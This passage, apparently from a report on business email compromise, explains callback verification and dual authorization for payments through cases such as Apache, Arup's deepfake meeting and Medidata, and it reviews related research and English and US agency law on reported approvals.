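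This argument rests on the causes of error, because the trials compared kinds of training and didn't test payment procedures. In the 1966 experiment, the hospital already had rules that should have stopped the overdose, but 21 nurses broke them at the request of a stranger on the phone. Each nurse could set the rules aside alone, just when the pressure to do so was greatest. The evidence therefore favors procedures that the person under pressure can't waive, such as the signed payment slip at the Singapore healthcare firm.

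## Confirming with the executive by callback

In a callback, an employee confirms an order by contacting the person who supposedly gave it, using contact details the company already had. Because this is a fixed procedure, the employee doesn't have to suspect anyone first. Medidata's clerk did much the same when she sent the president a new email, which exposed the fraud. Many employees do check orders in some way, but several of the largest losses happened after a check reached the wrong person.

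### The procedure, step by step

Suppose a clerk receives an email, apparently from the chief executive, ordering a $250,000 transfer to an unfamiliar account. A full callback has six steps:

1. The clerk holds the payment. No money leaves while the question is open, whatever deadline the email sets.
2. The clerk takes the chief executive's number from a record made before the email arrived, such as the staff directory. This prevents the fraudster from supplying a number that an accomplice will answer.
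3. The clerk speaks to the chief executive in person, because an assistant or a lawyer might repeat a false approval in good faith.
4. The clerk asks which payment the chief executive approved, and lets them state the amount and the account. "Did you approve the transfer?" invites a quick yes, possibly about a different transfer.
5. The clerk records who answered, what they said, which number the clerk dialed and where that number came from. Colleagues who handle the payment later can then see what the check consisted of.
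6. The clerk releases the payment only if the answer matches the request. If anyone changes the amount or the account afterwards, the clerk starts again. Otherwise a fraudster could get one payment confirmed and then alter it.

A callback can prevent a fraudulent change only if it happens before the change is made. The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report Key Highlights* (2026) covers 465 corporate treasury staff, some of whom described their own cases. In one case, a scammer took over an important supplier's mailbox and asked for a change of bank details. Someone entered the new details before the treasury department could confirm them.

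### Calling an executive and calling a supplier

The fourth step is harder than it looks, because few executives know a payee's account number. An executive can confirm that they want a payment made, but usually only the supplier can confirm which account it should go to. The supplier usually can't confirm that the executive approved the payment, so whom to call depends on which part of the request might be false.

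| What arrives | Whom to call | What the call may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An executive's order for an unusual payment | The executive | Whether the account belongs to the intended payee |
| A lawyer's or colleague's report that an executive has approved | The executive | Whether the account belongs to the intended payee |
| A supplier's notice of new bank details | The supplier | Whether the company owes the money and the right person has approved the payment |

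In a fake acquisition, calling the payee gives false assurance, since the payee is the fraudster and will confirm the account number. Calling the executive helps little when a fraudster has changed a supplier's bank details, because the executive may well have approved the invoice and will truthfully say so.

A first payment to a new supplier may need both calls. The company has no number on file for the supplier, so it has to find one from a source that the supplier's messages didn't point to. Neither call helps if the person who answers has also been fooled. If a fraudster has persuaded the chief executive to buy a nonexistent company, the executive will sincerely confirm the payment.

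### Apache and the number on the letterhead

Apache, a Houston oil producer, made a confirmation call and still lost money. The Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016) explains why.

In March 2013, a caller claiming to represent Petrofac, one of Apache's suppliers, asked an Apache employee in Scotland to change the bank account for Petrofac's payments. The employee asked for the request in writing, on the supplier's letterhead. The following week, the accounts payable department received an email from a domain that added "ltd" to Petrofac's real name. The email included a signed letter on Petrofac letterhead with both the old account details and the new number.

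An Apache employee called to verify the change, but dialed the number on that letterhead. The employee concluded from the call that the request was authentic, and another employee approved the change. A week later, Apache was paying Petrofac's genuine invoices into the criminals' account.

Within a month, Apache learned that Petrofac hadn't received £4.3 million (about $7 million). It recovered a substantial part of the money and put its remaining loss at about £1.5 million, before the insurance deductible.

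While deciding an insurance claim, the Fifth Circuit said it had no doubt that a properly directed call would have prevented the change. It suggested calling Petrofac through contact details Apache had used before. The record was thin, with no depositions, but the court's conclusion is hard to dispute because the real Petrofac had no reason to confirm an account that wasn't its own.

Employees still make this mistake. Another respondent to the Association for Financial Professionals described an accounts payable team that received new bank details from someone posing as a client and called the number in the email to confirm them. The company's system then failed to update the details correctly, so the first payment went to the right account. When the fraudster demanded payment again, the company sent a wire, but it came back because the fraudulent account couldn't accept wires. The company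 spoke to its actual client only after that. The failed update and the returned wire prevented a loss, not the callback.

### Principle Solutions and the false lawyer's answer

In the Principle Solutions fraud, Wells Fargo held the transfer and gave the controller two pieces of advice that pointed to different people. An attachment to the bank's email recommended that companies verify unusual payment requests "with a phone call to the requestor." The dissenting judge in the Eleventh Circuit read "requestor" as the managing director, because the order was sent in his name. But the controller could also have read it as "Mark Leach," the supposed lawyer, because he had given her the amount and the bank details.

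She said that a bank employee told her to ask Leach how he had received the instructions, and that the bank released the money after she passed on his answer.

The bank's fraud consultant had also left her a voicemail, which she hadn't listened to when she contacted Leach. The court record doesn't show what was in it.

The bank asked the wrong person, and its question was also weak. Leach could give any plausible account of how he had received the instructions, because the bank had nothing to compare it with. If someone had asked the managing director to state the amount and the payee, he would have had no payment to describe.

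The majority concluded that the fraudsters had prepared for this kind of check, while the dissenting judge thought the hold had given the company a real opportunity to discover the fraud. Both can be right, because a bank's hold gives the customer time to reach the executive, but the customer still has to do so.

### Arup and the video meeting

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, saw evidence that seemed much better than a phone call. Fortune (2024) reports a resulting loss of $25.6 million (HK$200 million) in 15 transfers.

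The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to the city's legislature in June 2024, describes the fraud without naming the company. Someone posing as the chief financial officer at the British head office emailed the employee and invited him to a group video meeting about confidential transactions. According to Dezeen, police said he was suspicious at first but felt reassured when he saw people who looked and sounded like colleagues. The fraudster continued to send payment instructions by instant message after the meeting.

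The people on the screen were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. Police believe the fraudster made them from public video and audio and recorded the whole meeting in advance, so the employee never had a real conversation with anyone. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext after giving the instructions.

A police inspector quoted in The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* explained why a recording can fool employees. They generally don't interrupt their supervisors, and scammers often claim to be busy and leave right after giving orders, before anyone can ask for clarification.

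According to Business Insider India, the employee discovered the fraud about a week later, when he contacted headquarters. Contacting headquarters before the first transfer would probably have stopped the fraud. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that the criminals hadn't compromised any of the firm's systems. So the firm's usual contact details for London were probably still safe to use.

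### Who chooses the route and who controls it

At all three companies, an employee got some form of confirmation before the money left, but from a source the fraudster had chosen. Apache's employee dialed a number in the forged letter, Principle's controller asked a lawyer introduced in the forged email, and Arup's employee joined a meeting at the fraudster's invitation.

Switching to a different medium didn't help Apache, which moved its check from email to phone, or Arup, which moved from email to video, because the fraudster controlled both channels in each case. Arup's check wasn't made safer by the presence of several colleagues who all seemed to know about the payment, because they all came from a single recording.

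An employee who chooses how to contact the executive can still reach the fraudster, as Medidata's clerk would have done if the fraudster had controlled the president's mailbox. A callback therefore works only if the fraudster neither chooses the contact route nor controls it. Taking the contact details from older records usually keeps the fraudster from choosing the route, but keeping the fraudster from controlling it requires separate protection. This condition doesn't depend on telephones, so it also applies when an AI agent checks an approval through software.

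### Cloned voices and hijacked numbers

Voice cloning, which uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice, can fool employees who rely on recognizing their boss's voice on an incoming call. The British website GMAL describes a 2019 fraud in which criminals imitated the voice of a parent company's chief executive and got a British energy company to send €220,000 to a supposed Hungarian supplier. Voice cloning alone doesn't defeat a callback, because it doesn't let the fraudster answer the real executive's phone.

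If the executive doesn't pick up, the employee may leave a message and later get a call from someone claiming to be the executive. That call doesn't prove the caller's identity, because a fraudster can clone the executive's voice and forge the number on the display. The employee should hang up and dial the stored number again.

Hong Kong police advise people to test a suspicious video caller by asking them to turn their head, or by asking questions to check their identity. These tests might have exposed the fake meeting at Arup, because a recording can't respond to them. They are less reliable against software that alters a face or voice live. Greig told the World Economic Forum that he had spent about 45 minutes trying to make a real-time deepfake of himself with open-source software. The result wasn't very convincing, but he was surprised by how much he had managed in that time.

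Employees shouldn't count on spotting a good deepfake. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts people's ability to identify deepfakes at 55–60%, barely better than chance. Any such figure depends on which fakes people see, but it gives little reason to let an employee release a payment because someone on a call looks or sounds like the executive.

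A hijacked phone number is a more direct threat. A criminal may use pretexting to persuade a mobile carrier to move an executive's number to a SIM card the criminal controls. The company then dials the correct number from its own records and reaches the criminal. If the criminal also has a clone of the executive's voice and knows the details of the payment, the clerk could follow all six steps and still release the money.

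In the survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 36% of organizations reported fraudulent texts from a known number on a compromised device. That percentage probably covers only organizations that fraudsters had targeted by text, since just 28% of those that experienced payment fraud reported any fraudulent texts. The finding still shows that a familiar number doesn't prove who is using it.

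For large payments, a company can add a second way to reach the executive, such as a desk phone number already on file or a conversation in person. It can also agree on a passcode in advance, so that a fraudster who has taken over the executive's phone number would still need the code. Of the organizations surveyed, 42% use passcodes that are known only to the two parties to a wire transfer and never put in an email.

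Deepfakes remain a small part of the reported problem. Of organizations that experienced payment fraud in 2025, 7% reported a deepfake attempt, while 70% reported BEC or other fraudulent email. The Hong Kong government counted three fraud cases involving AI deepfakes from January to November 2024. The true figures are probably higher, but a company that still calls phone numbers taken from incoming letters should fix that simpler problem first.

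### Altered records and skipped calls

The reliability of a number on file depends on how it was added. In LevelBlue's examples of contact details swapping, a fraudster announces a supplier's "new" phone number before asking for money. The fraudster may have planted the number weeks before the request, so a record's age alone doesn't make it safe.

Companies can guard against this by verifying a supplier's new phone number as they would a new bank account. An employee calls the old number before saving the new one. The record keeps both numbers and the date of the change, so anyone making a callback can see whether the number changed recently. If the old number no longer works, the employee can try another known contact at the supplier.

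In the survey, 96% of organizations have policies to verify changes to invoices, bank deposits and contact details. But the survey combines all three in one item, so it doesn't show how many organizations check a new phone number as carefully as a new bank account.

An employee may also skip the call, for the same reasons that employees obey unchecked orders. A company can set up its payment system to block a payment until someone enters a record of the callback. That makes the step harder to forget, but an employee can still fill in the form without calling, or call the wrong number and truthfully enter "confirmed by phone," as Apache's employee could have done. The form is more useful if it requires the employee to record where the number came from, or if the system displays the stored number to dial.

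Companies also need a plan for executives who can't be reached. Fraudsters like to write when the real executive is away, and a clerk with a deadline may be tempted to accept an assistant's word. A deputy already authorized to approve such payments can decide instead. If the deputy can't be reached either, the clerk holds the payment until one of them can be.

### How often companies call, and what it stops

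In the survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 94% of organizations said they used callback, verifying transfer requests by calling an authorized contact at the payee on a number from official records. Sixty-three percent of respondents rated the measure very effective, the highest share for any of the eight measures listed, and 31% rated it effective. By comparison, 42% rated staff training very effective.

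These are treasury staff's opinions about controls their own organizations use, so they don't measure how much money callback saves. The question also concerns calls to the payee, and none of the eight measures is a call to the company's own executive, which matters most when someone has forged an approval.

A survey by Trustpair, which sells account validation, was less reassuring. It found that 13% of companies had no process for validating suppliers' bank accounts, and only 32% validated them continuously or in real time, according to CFO Dive's *AI fraud outpaces human defenses as 71% of US companies report rise* (2026). The survey asked a different question, so its results don't directly contradict the 94%.

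Neither survey provides a controlled estimate of how much fraud callbacks prevent, which would require comparing losses at similar companies with and without the procedure. Because 94% of the 465 respondents use callbacks, only about 28 don't, too few for a useful comparison even if the two groups were otherwise alike. The Association for Financial Professionals reports that 20 of every 100 fraud attempts succeed, but it doesn't separate companies that made a callback from those that didn't. Its payment fraud figures also include crimes such as check forgery, which a call about a wire transfer wouldn't prevent.

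The 94% is also a share of organizations, not of payments. A treasurer may know the company has a callback rule without knowing how often staff follow it or which number they dial.

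## Requiring a second approver

A callback rule depends on one employee making the call. Many companies also prohibit employees from sending a large payment alone. Under dual authorization, an action needs approval from two people or credential holders. Anti-corruption bodies call this the four-eyes principle.

Separation of duties is a broader rule that divides the steps of a transaction among several employees. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, gives the example that whoever approves a supplier's payments shouldn't also set up that supplier in the system. A dishonest employee would then need an accomplice.

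### How a bank portal enforces the rule

Suppose a company wants to wire $80,000 to a supplier and has turned on dual authorization in its online banking portal. The details vary between banks, but the process typically works like this:

1. An administrator at the company gives some users the right to enter payments and others the right to release them. A user may hold both rights, but the portal won't let anyone release a payment they entered.
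2. A clerk logs in and enters the supplier's name, the account number and the amount. The portal saves the payment as pending, and no money moves.
3. A manager logs in with separate credentials, looks at the entry, and releases or rejects it.
4. The bank sends the money only after the release. If the clerk edits the payment first, a well-designed portal asks for a new approval.

Requiring a second approver works well against the problems it was designed for. A clerk who tries to pay herself has to get the entry past a manager who doesn't share her motive, and if she mistypes an amount, a colleague may notice. The rule also stops a thief who has stolen only one login, so it mattered that the customer in the Choice Escrow case had declined it. It offers much less protection if the manager shares a password with the clerk, or if one administrator can create a second user without anyone else's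 consent.

U.S. Bank recommends dual control to its customers because it allows for two levels of scrutiny. The bank's portal can require two logins, but it can't make the second person scrutinize the request.

A second approver has a good chance of catching theft and typing errors because these problems start with one employee. In BEC, the mistake starts with a forged message, which the fraudster can send to both approvers.

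### Two honest approvers and one forged message

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that an approver accepts a forged request, and assume it is the same for both approvers. If their errors are unrelated, the probability that both accept is p × p. If their errors tend to occur together, it is higher:

P(both accept) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two approvers' errors. They err independently when r = 0 and always make the same decision when r = 1.

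The formula can be read as a mixture in which the two approvers decide as if they were one person in a fraction r of cases and independently in the rest. Both accept with probability p in the first case and p² in the second. The average is r·p + (1 − r)·p², which is the same formula rearranged.

The table uses p = 0.2. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of real approvers.

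| Correlation r | Probability that both accept | Probability that the second accepts if the first has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

If the two approvers' errors are independent, adding the second approver cuts successful forgeries from 20 in 100 to 4. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12 get through. At a correlation of 1, all 20 still get through, even though the company has doubled the work.

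Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. The company in the earlier example receives 50 fraudulent requests a year and falls for 2% of them, which gives it a 64% chance of at least one loss. An independent second approver would lower that chance to about 2%. If the two approvers' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would still be about 40%.

At Medidata, both officers relied on the same forged email, so their errors were probably highly correlated. The ABA Journal cites the case as an example of criminals getting around a two-person rule by deceiving several employees at once. But the errors weren't perfectly correlated, because only one officer became suspicious of the second transfer. One case isn't enough to estimate r, but it shows that a second approver who reads the same forgery can notice something the first one missed.

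The formula assumes that adding an approver doesn't change p, but it might. If each approver relaxes because the other is also checking, p could rise from 0.2 to 0.3. With a correlation of 0.8, both would then accept about 26% of forgeries, more than the 20% that one careful approver would accept alone. The same arithmetic applies to any pair of approvers, including two AI agents that read the same message.

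### Independent and primed checks in hospitals

Hospitals offer some of the most detailed data on second checks, because many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it. In an independent double-check, the second nurse checks the dose without knowing what the first found. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "This is five milligrams, can you confirm?"

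For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but rarely did them independently. Primed double-checks were no better than checks by a single nurse at reducing the number or severity of errors. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

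A later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, cites the study as finding that only about 1% of checks were fully independent, even where more than 90% of the required checks took place. A hospital that judged its rule by counting signatures would have concluded that it was working.

Errors were less likely and less serious when nurses double-checked without being required to, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a summary of the same study. A colleague may look harder when asked for real help than when asked for a routine signature. But the nurses chose which doses to double-check, so those doses may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the error rate.

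*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double-checking was better than single-checking. It rated three of the studies as good quality. One of these found a significant link between double-checking and fewer errors, one found none, and one reported only how often nurses did the checks.

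The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that high-quality studies were lacking but defended independent double-checks when hospitals use them judiciously. The review doesn't rule out that position, because only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones. If most of the checks were primed, the weak results are little evidence of how well independent ones work.

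Nurses prime each other for understandable reasons. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations and interviews in children's units, found that nurses lacked the staff and time for independent checks, and that some thought a second check of a familiar drug was unnecessary. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process when the dose hadn't changed in three shifts. The researchers described the resulting checks as "performative at best."

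A finance manager with 40 payments to release on a Friday afternoon has the same reasons to trust the clerk's work, so the hospital studies give companies good reason to suspect that many second approvals are primed. The studies can't show how many frauds an independent approval would stop, because they measured accidental errors rather than deliberate attempts to mislead both nurses.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* advises the second nurse to check the dose directly from the original order. That works if the order is genuine, but in a fake-executive fraud the original order is the forgery. Two clerks could independently compare a payment with the forged email, and both would find that the amount and account number matched.

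A second approver in a finance department must not rely on the first approver's conclusions, and must also have evidence that didn't come from the request, such as their own callback to the executive or the clerk's record of one.

### Laboratory tests of the four-eyes principle

In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) used a bribery game with 192 participants at the University of Munich to test whether a second decision-maker makes corruption less likely. The instructions used neutral language and didn't mention corruption.

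In each round, one participant, the client, could offer an official up to 12 units of play money, and the experimenter tripled the offer. An official who accepted could spend 4 units to give the client a benefit of 16, at a cost of 24 to outsiders. The outsiders were other participants or, in some sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two decided jointly. The two voted separately, and voted again if they disagreed. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they didn't agree after that, the corrupt deal failed, so either official could block it.

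A single official completed 25% of the possible deals. Two officials completed 47% when each received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. Clients offered more on average when two officials split the bribe, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because pairs also completed more deals than single officials at most of the larger bribe sizes.

If two officials had each agreed to 25% of deals independently, about 6% would have gone through. Even if their decisions had been perfectly correlated, only 25% would have gone through, because under the formula two approvers can't accept more often than one does alone. So working in pairs must have made each official more willing to take part. Schikora's analysis of their messages suggests that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the people who would be harmed.

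In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the second person on the briber's side. This had no effect when participants played once but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. The effect of a second person seems to depend on who that person is and what they stand to gain.

Both experiments are about people who choose to do wrong, so they are more relevant to employees who steal together than to BEC. Medidata's officers had nothing to gain from the payment and thought it was proper. For honest approvers, the Munich result is mainly a reason not to assume that p stays the same when two people decide together, especially if they discuss the decision first.

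### Approval rules at nine defrauded companies

The nine listed companies that the SEC investigated for its October 2018 report already had approval rules. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *SEC Issues Report on Cybersecurity Internal Controls* (2018), a law firm's summary, the companies had set levels of authorization for payment requests, required management approval for outgoing wires, and verified changes to supplier data. Each still lost at least $1 million, and two lost more than $30 million.

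At one company, the accounting employee who received the forged emails didn't follow the dual authorization rule and told unqualified subordinates to sign off on the wire transfers. Covington's *SEC Report Calls for Better Internal Accounting Controls for Cyber-Related Threats* (2018) says instead that the subordinates initiated the payments. In both accounts, more than one person took part, but only the deceived employee made a decision. A subordinate has much the same reason to obey the accountant as the accountant has to obey the supposed chief executive, so the subordinate is likely to repeat the accountant's mistake almost every time.

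At another company, an employee misread the authorization policy and thought he could give approvals reserved for the chief financial officer. A portal that set a payment limit for each login could have blocked him, whatever he thought the policy meant.

The SEC also found that employees at all nine companies misread the existing controls, and thought emailed instructions were enough to justify a large transfer or a change of bank details. A rule that "the chief executive must approve" makes this mistake easy, because an email from the chief executive looks like approval. The rule has to specify what counts as approval, such as a release from the executive's own login or a recorded callback.

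Seniority offered little protection. In two cases, chief accounting officers initiated the payments. Repeated payments didn't make employees suspicious either. One company made 14 wire transfers over several weeks before a foreign bank uncovered the fraud, and another paid eight invoices over several months until the real supplier complained that it hadn't been paid.

Separation of duties even helped some of the supplier frauds. The fraudsters typically wrote to purchasing staff, who passed the new bank details to the accounting staff responsible for supplier records. This division keeps a dishonest buyer from redirecting payments alone, but here the buyers were honest, and the accounting staff received the forged details from a colleague they had reason to trust.

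Many employees asked no questions, even when a request was "clearly outside of the employee's domain," as the SEC put it (quoted in Chabinsky, Rutta and colleagues, *Stop Payment*, 2018). Some emails discouraged questions by implying that a government body was overseeing the deal. In a few, that body was the SEC itself (Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues, *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*).

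Asking questions doesn't always stop a fraudulent payment. The law firm Fredrikson describes a company whose accountant received an emailed order from the chief executive for several wires totaling over $100,000. The accountant phoned the chief executive, who was traveling overseas, but couldn't reach him. When he replied to the email with a question, he was reprimanded and told to get it done. A controller also raised questions, but the company sent the money because the request seemed urgent. A second approver needs permission to hold a payment until any doubts are resolved, even if the request appears to come from the chief executive.

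Fraudsters can also keep each request below the amount that requires a second approval. Old National Bank's *Wire Transfer Scams* warns that they often ask for smaller sums for this reason, and may keep asking until someone notices. A company can respond by applying the threshold to the day's total payments, or by requiring a second approver for the first payment to any new account, whatever the amount.

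All nine companies strengthened their payment approvals and their checks on supplier changes afterwards, and the SEC took no enforcement action. The SEC's cases show how approval rules fail, but not how often, because it looked only at companies that had lost money, not those where a second approver had rejected the forged request. Gibson Dunn (2018), another law firm, is concerned that enforcement investigators may judge controls in hindsight and treat any control that didn't prevent a loss as inadequate.

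### A paper signature in Singapore

The attempted fraud at the Singapore healthcare firm, where scammers posed as the chairman and the managing director in a Teams chat, shows an approval rule working. One of the firm's directors, whom The Straits Times calls Jane, said the scammers' urgency had made the chief financial officer anxious to get the job done, and asked how anyone could reject a request that seemed to come from the firm's two most prominent figures. The firm required a physically signed payment slip before any transfer, so stopping the payment didn't depend on the chief financial officer rejecting the request. She had believed the scammers, but the S$120,000 stayed in the account.

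A signature protects a payment only if the fraudster can't supply it. Apache's employees also had a signed letter, but the criminals had emailed it to them. The Singapore firm required a handwritten signature on its own payment slip, which only someone with access to the paper could provide. The newspaper doesn't say who had to sign. If the chief financial officer could have signed alone, the rule would have given her little more than time to think. Jane believed that the money would have been lost without the rule, which suggests that the slip needed someone else's signature and so worked as a form of dual authorization. It also had an advantage over the approvals at Medidata, because asking for a signature on paper would probably have brought the chief financial officer face to face with someone outside the chat.

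This is one case, told by a director of the firm. An employee under enough pressure might have found a way around the slip. The rule also applied only to payments, so it couldn't have stopped an employee from sending the financial statements the scammers asked for first. After the attempt, the firm told its bank, UOB, to monitor large transactions and make transfers only with proper authorization.

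## What the law says about relying on a reported approval

If a company pays on a false report of approval and can't get the money back, the loss falls on the company, its bank or its insurer. Which of them pays depends partly on agency law, the rules on when one person's words or acts bind another. Here "agent" means anyone who acts for a principal, such as an employee or a broker, not an AI system.

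An agent has actual authority if the principal gave it to them. Apparent authority, which English judges also call ostensible authority, protects outsiders who had good reason to believe the agent had actual authority. Suppose a firm lets a sales manager sign contracts for years and then privately tells him to stop. If the manager signs another contract with a customer who hasn't heard about the change, the customer can normally still enforce it.

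The appearance of authority has to come from the principal. Under the test in the High Court's *Stavrinides v Bank of Cyprus* (2019), the customer must show that someone with real authority to manage the company's business presented the agent as authorized, by words or conduct, and that the customer reasonably relied on this. The agent's own claim doesn't count, since otherwise anyone could bind a company by claiming to speak for it. The fake lawyers in the Medidata and Principle Solutions frauds would fail this test, because every sign of their authority came from the fraudsters.

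The law is less settled when a genuine employee admits that he can't approve a deal himself but reports that his superiors have approved it. English judges have disagreed about whether an outsider can hold the company to such a report.

### Armagas and the three-year charter

In 1980, Mundogas, a gas trading and shipping company, wanted to resell a ship that it had an option to buy. Two Danish shipowners were interested, but only if Mundogas would charter the ship back from them for three years. Mundogas's chartering manager, Harald Magelssen, had authority to agree to the sale but not to the charter.

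According to the House of Lords' judgment in *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas (The Ocean Frost)* (1986), Magelssen instead conspired with a shipbroker who had offered him "a piece of the ship." The broker told the buyers that Magelssen had sought and obtained specific approval for the charter. The buyers agreed to keep the charter secret from Mundogas's chartering department.

The scheme collapsed in 1982, after charter rates fell. Mundogas tried to hand the ship back, and the buyers' company, Armagas, sued it for breaking the three-year charter.

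The trial judge found that Magelssen had no actual or apparent authority to agree to the charter. But he held that Magelssen had apparent authority to tell the buyers that Mundogas had approved it, so the charter was binding. The Court of Appeal reversed this decision, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, upheld the reversal.

Lord Justice Robert Goff thought it made no sense for the trial judge to distinguish between two false claims an agent might make about his own authority. If the agent says "I have authority to sign," the principal is not bound. On the trial judge's view, the same agent could bind the principal by saying "I went back to head office and got authority."

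Lord Keith, who gave the main speech in the House of Lords, left room for rare exceptions, such as a principal telling an outsider to take the agent's word on whether approval had been given. Mundogas had done nothing like that, and the buyer, Armagas, had in fact relied on the broker's lie. Armagas also argued that it had too little time to confirm the approval with Mundogas directly, but Lord Keith called that difficulty irrelevant.

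### First Energy and the branch manager's letter

Seven years later, the Court of Appeal held a bank to an approval that its head office had never given. First Energy was negotiating a loan facility with Mr. Jamison, the senior manager of Hungarian International Bank's Manchester branch. Leow explains in *Attribution and Agency* that First Energy knew Jamison couldn't approve the facility himself. But he signed a letter that the court read as an offer, and therefore as a sign that the bank had approved the deal internally.

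Lord Justice Steyn reasoned that contract law should protect the reasonable expectations of honest people. According to Magrath (1993), in *Law Report*, he also thought a ruling for the bank would conflict with how banks and business customers negotiate loans. A customer usually learns of head office's decision from the manager it has been dealing with. In *Stavrinides*, the High Court took the ruling to mean that it was unrealistic to expect First Energy to check with a managing director in London.

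Leow's objection is one Goff had already made. As Leow puts it, a principal escapes the contract if the agent says "I approved the deal," but not if he says "I got approval for the deal," so a dishonest agent can choose the second wording.

One answer is that the agent's job matters more than his wording. The bank had given Jamison a job that would ordinarily include passing on head office's decisions, so the customer was relying on something the bank had done. That explains the result, but courts must still judge how much a job title implies, as they did with Magelssen, a vice president whose job included negotiating charters.

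Legal scholars disagree about how far the law should protect people who rely on a reported approval. Ian Brown argued in 1995 for expanding the traditional principles to support *First Energy*, according to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 5 Further Reading*. Watts, in *Some Wear and Tear on Armagas v Mundogas*, defends the requirement that the principal have held the agent out as authorized. He accepts a tension between protecting people from deals they never agreed to and protecting people who reasonably trusted an intermediary's report.

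### Kelly v Fraser and authority to pass on a decision

The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, considered this problem in *Kelly v Fraser* (2012). Naniwadekar (2012) sets out the facts in *Ostensible Authority and Estoppel*. Mr. Fraser, the chief executive of Island Life Insurance Company, wanted to move his pension savings from a previous employer's scheme into Island Life's. Only the trustees of Island Life's scheme could approve the transfer, but they had delegated daily administration to the company's employee benefits division.

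The head of that division, Mr. Masters, wrote to Fraser that the trustees had made the transfer, but they had never seen the request. When the scheme was being wound up, the trustees had to calculate Fraser's share, and the question was whether they could deny that the transfer had taken place.

Lord Sumption held that an agent can't acquire authority just by claiming it. But an organization can make a subordinate who can't approve a transaction the person who tells outsiders about the decision. A company secretary, for example, announces the board's decisions but can't make them. The trustees had put Masters's division in that position, so they couldn't deny what he had told Fraser. It was enough that Fraser had lost a real opportunity to protect his interests in some other way.

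Lord Sumption explained *Armagas* as a case in which the buyers already knew that Magelssen lacked authority for such a deal. That distinction is workable but incomplete, because First Energy also knew the limits of Jamison's authority. The cases differ mostly in how ordinary it was for someone in each man's job to report that kind of decision.

The Privy Council applied both lines of reasoning in a 2019 case from Bermuda, *East Asia Company Ltd v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo*. A director had agreed to sell the company's only asset, and the buyer believed him when he said he had authority. The buyer's staff had read the company's bye-laws, which left such decisions to the board, but never saw a board resolution. The Privy Council endorsed the reasoning of the Bermuda Court of Appeal, which had contrasted this one-off sale with a bank manager's routine loan and added that producing evidence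 of board approval would have been "neither difficult, expensive or time consuming."

A company can bind itself by letting an intermediary announce approvals as part of the job. If a director's assistant regularly tells suppliers which orders the director has approved, and the company honors those orders, a supplier has a good argument for relying on the next announcement. The argument is much weaker if the deal is unusual.

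Even when the outsider wins, judges and scholars disagree about how much the outsider should recover. In *Stavrinides*, the deputy judge used the term "conduit authority" for the power to communicate a decision. He said that an outsider who relies on such a report can generally recover only the resulting losses, such as money spent preparing for a loan. Leow replies that apparent authority prevents the principal from denying the agent's statement, so the principal must treat the deal as approved.

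The judge didn't have to settle the point. The alleged approval was a letter from a relationship manager at Laiki Bank writing off about £3 million of a customer's debts, with a handwritten note that a superior had agreed by telephone. The superior could write off only £10,000 on his own authority. The judge found that the manager had invented the phone call, that the bank had never held him out as able to report such a decision, and that the customer knew it.

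### When a report calls for a check

An outsider who has reason to doubt an agent's authority must make reasonable inquiries before relying on it. English law imposes no general duty to check when there is no such reason. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in *Giwa v JNFX Ltd* (2025), as described in *Court Of Appeal Finds PSP Liable For Deceitful Representations Made By Agent* (Malhotra, 2025).

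A Nigerian currency broker dealt with a man who signed his emails as "Head of Global Markets" at JNFX, a British payment company. JNFX's directors were copied on several of the emails and never objected. On the tenth transaction, the man falsely promised that the dollars would arrive, and the court held JNFX liable. It gave little weight to a footer in small grey text on the emails that purported to limit his authority.

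The court found that the broker had no reason for suspicion. He had also asked a director and received confirmation, which would have counted as a reasonable inquiry if one had been necessary. A callback to a principal can therefore strengthen a legal claim as well as expose a fraud.

The rule is weak against BEC because the duty begins only when something seems suspicious, which may never happen if fraudsters succeed in making a request look normal.

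### Authorized and unauthorized payments in the United States

Most business wire transfers in the United States fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Article 4A treats a payment order as authorized if the customer approved it or if agency law binds the customer to it. When a fraudster tricks a clerk who has authority to send payments into sending one, the order is normally authorized and the company bears the loss, because the deception doesn't remove the clerk's authority.

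A customer may have to bear the loss from an unauthorized order, such as one sent by a thief with a stolen login. The bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for verifying that orders come from the customer. The bank can then treat an unauthorized order as the customer's if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it, and any written instructions from the customer, in good faith.

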